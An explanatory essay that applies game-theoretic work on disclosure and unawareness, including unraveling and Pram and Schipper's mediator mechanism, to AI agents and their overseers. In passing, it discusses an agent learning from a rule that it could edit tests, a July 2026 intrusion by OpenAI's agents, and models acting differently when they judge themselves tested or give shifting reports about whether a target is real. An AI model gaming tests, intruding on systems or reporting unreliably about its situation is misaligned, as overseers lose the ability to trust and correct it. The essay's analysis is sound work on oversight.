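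Economists have a standard argument that this doesn't matter much when the information is verifiable. Suppose a seller's agent knows how well its product protects customer data, on a scale from 1 to 5, and can either prove the score or keep quiet. All scores are equally likely, and the buyer's agent pays a price equal to the score it expects. If every seller kept quiet, the price would be 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 prove their scores. Silence now means a score of 1, 2 or 3, which is worth 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 prove theirs. Silence is then worth 1.5, so sellers with a 2 prove theirs too. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from proving its score, and its silence reveals it. Game theorists call this unraveling. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces it to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, and notes that it depends on sellers preferring to reveal their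 own type rather than be grouped with others, which isn't true in many settings.

Every step of the argument also requires the buyer to notice the seller's silence. A buyer's agent that has never thought about data protection pays 3 to a seller who doesn't mention it. *Dynamic Awareness* makes this point about a buyer who doesn't know that a rating exists. Not seeing the rating doesn't change his beliefs, so any seller with a below-average rating prefers to leave him unaware of it. In the example, sellers with a 1 or a 2 keep quiet and are overpaid by 1.5 on average.

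*Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) derives both results from one solution concept. It assumes cautious players, who never completely rule out a strategy that could still make sense for the other side. Cautious players who are aware of everything reason their way to full disclosure one step at a time, much as in the example, but when players are unaware of something, this reasoning can stop before it gets there.

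Caution also affects what an informed player is willing to mention. A player who wants the other to avoid an action can safely mention it if certain that the other won't take it, but a cautious player allows for the chance that the other will, and so says nothing. Heifetz and colleagues apply their concept to Ozbay's 2007 game, in which one player can make another aware of new possibilities before the second acts, and the second considers why the first mentioned them. Their prediction matches Ozbay's. An overseer faces the same choice when writing rules for an AI agent, because an agent that reads a rule against editing the tests learns that it could edit them.

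Disclosure can also depend on who else would suffer from it. In an example by Francetich and Schipper, one type of contractor earns more if the buyer is unaware of another type, so he accepts the contract she offers without mentioning the other type. The other type may sensibly either speak up or stay silent.

Competition gives a seller with a good score a reason to raise a subject that its rival has avoided. According to Heifetz and colleagues, Schipper and Woo found that political competition and negative campaigning in elections both affect whether information comes out when voters haven't thought of all the issues.

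Laboratory evidence suggests that unraveling is incomplete even when everybody knows what could be disclosed. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, found that people in a simple two-player game disclosed favourable information but withheld less favourable information. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, report that in experiments with a single relevant attribute, receivers tend to stay too optimistic about what they haven't been told.

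An experiment on unawareness therefore needs a comparison group, and *Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2017) included one. Buyers chose how many units to buy of a good whose quality had two dimensions. Some buyers were uncertain about both dimensions, while others were uncertain about the first and didn't know that the second existed. The theory predicts unraveling only for the first group, and Heifetz and colleagues say that the experiment gave this prediction "some support". The distinction matters because a buyer who is too trusting can learn to treat silence as bad news, but that lesson doesn't help a buyer who doesn't know that the undisclosed dimension exists.

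### Paying participants to mention what others have missed

Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, design a procedure that gives participants a reason to reveal possibilities others haven't thought of. They first show why an ordinary auction fails to do this. Suppose two bidders want an object that the first values at 2. The second values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she knew about a use she hasn't thought of. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, the first bidder wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he mentioned the other use, she would bid 3 and win, and he would gain nothing. So he keeps quiet and gets the object, even though she would value it more if she knew about that use.

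Their procedure works like this:

1. Each participant reports its costs or values, itemised by every factor it has thought of.
2. A mediator combines the factors from all the reports and sends everyone the same list.
3. Each participant extends its report to cover the new factors. It can't change the figures it has already given, but it can add factors it held back earlier.
4. The mediator repeats the second and third steps until no report changes, and then chooses the outcome with the highest total value.

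In one of Pram and Schipper's examples, two contractors bid for a project with three sources of cost, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The first has thought of $a$ and $b$ and reports $23+41=64$. The second has thought of $b$ and $c$ and reports $38+29=67$. Each then learns about the item it missed. The first adds 16 for $c$, which brings its total to 80. This is the lower full cost, so the first contractor gets the job.

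A message can be useful here without containing any information in the usual sense. In Pram and Schipper's example, a contractor says that workers digging near a railway station may or may not find an unexploded wartime bomb. The statement is true whatever happens, so it rules nothing out, but a buyer who had never thought of bombs can now ask every contractor what a delay would cost.

The payments have two parts. The first comes from a standard scheme in which each participant pays for whatever loss its presence causes the others, so reporting honest figures is its best choice regardless of what the others report. The second is a reward for a participant who reports the complete list of factors before anyone else. The reward is large enough to cover the most that participant could lose by speaking up, and the other participants share the cost.

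In the auction, the first bidder now mentions the other use and receives a reward of 1, the same amount he would have gained by keeping quiet. The second bidder gets the object, which is worth 3 to her, and pays 2 for it plus 1 to fund the reward. Neither bidder is better or worse off than before. The total value has risen from 2 to 3, and the whole gain goes to whoever runs the auction.

Pram and Schipper prove that each participant does best at every stage by reporting honestly and completely, as far as it can foresee the consequences. The procedure then needs at most three rounds and chooses the best outcome given the participants' combined knowledge. A version of it never runs a deficit, which weakens the usual excuse that unforeseen problems made a project go over budget.

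But some participants may regret joining. In another example, a bidder expects to lose the auction and pay nothing. Her rival then mentions a factor that makes the object worth 2 to her and less to him. She wins, pays 1 for the object and 2 for his reward, and ends up with −1. Someone who suspects that others know more may therefore refuse to take part. Pram and Schipper solve this for procurement by having the buyer pay the reward, so no contractor can lose money.

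Participants might also bring up irrelevant factors to earn the reward, so Pram and Schipper describe a modified version that ignores such factors when calculating payments. Their work is purely theoretical, and they acknowledge that their model assumes participants immediately know what a new factor would cost them, whereas in practice they might have to investigate.

The proof assumes that participants can hide factors they know about but can't report ones they haven't thought of. This is questionable for AI agents, since a language model can easily list many plausible risks with invented costs. The mediator would need a way to check them. Pooling also adds little if all the agents are copies of one model and overlook the same factors.

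Something like the first three steps happened among AI developers in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own transcripts. But OpenAI did not get the reward for disclosing first. It got bad publicity, while its competitors learned what to check.

### Which measures reach which errors

The practical measures available to developers and overseers correct different kinds of mistake:

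| Measure | What it can correct | What it leaves in place | Use with AI agents so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate probe | A false belief about how another player would answer an untried move | Rival explanations that predict the same answer | Tests and replayed transcripts |
| Shared records | Conflicting beliefs among players who have seen different things | Beliefs about moves that nobody has made | Companies compared evidence after the July 2026 intrusion |
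| Outside audit | Possibilities the developer never considered | Possibilities the auditor never considered | After the same intrusion |
| Agreed priors or bargaining rules | Mismatches between separately built agents | Mistakes that all the developers share | Apparently none; still a proposal |
| Credible statements | False beliefs about surroundings, permissions or penalties | Anything the speaker is wrong about | Experiments on replayed transcripts |

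Developers can easily run probes by replaying the same moment with a different move. A deployed agent bears the loss when its probe fails, so it won't try one if it thinks its partner is very unlikely to reciprocate. The company running a marketplace could change that by refunding what an agent loses on a failed probe. The agent would then have reason to try unless it was certain that its partner was hostile.

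Shared records would help the sellers' agents that always open guarded, because the records would include other agents' attempts at an open message. But they could also show which agents can be exploited. Somebody also has to suspect that the records are connected before comparing them, and OpenAI and Hugging Face compared theirs only after the 2026 intrusion.

Outside auditors can raise hypotheses that a developer hasn't considered, as the METR and Redwood Research investigators did about the motive of OpenAI's agents. But if auditors examine each agent alone, they will approve both fair agents that collide in Chicken. To catch that failure, they would have to run different developers' agents against each other, so competing developers would have to give one auditor access to their agents.

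Agreed priors address this kind of mismatch, but Clifton's proposal to choose whichever estimate best fits the shared data doesn't always give an answer because, as he argued in later work on identifiability, several models of an agent may predict the same observations. The developers would then have to negotiate, and each would prefer the prior that favours its own agent. They would also need a way to put the agreed prior into a trained model, whose priors nobody can simply write down.

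Telling an agent the facts is the quickest way to correct its picture of its situation. In Anthropic's replays, a model acted differently when told that the internet was live or that it could stop without penalty. But in the original tests, the error came from the developer's statement about internet access. A model's statements to its developer can also be unreliable. Mythos 5, for example, gave shifting estimates of whether its target was real.

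A statement should change an agent's beliefs only if the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that it is in a test, and then reads that its target is a real system. If developers always say this about real systems and falsely say it in 1% of tests, the agent should put the chance that the target is real at 84%. If they say it in half of all tests to make the tests more convincing, the agent should put the chance at under 10%. Developers who use false statements to make tests realistic therefore give agents less reason to believe true warnings that developers may need to send later.
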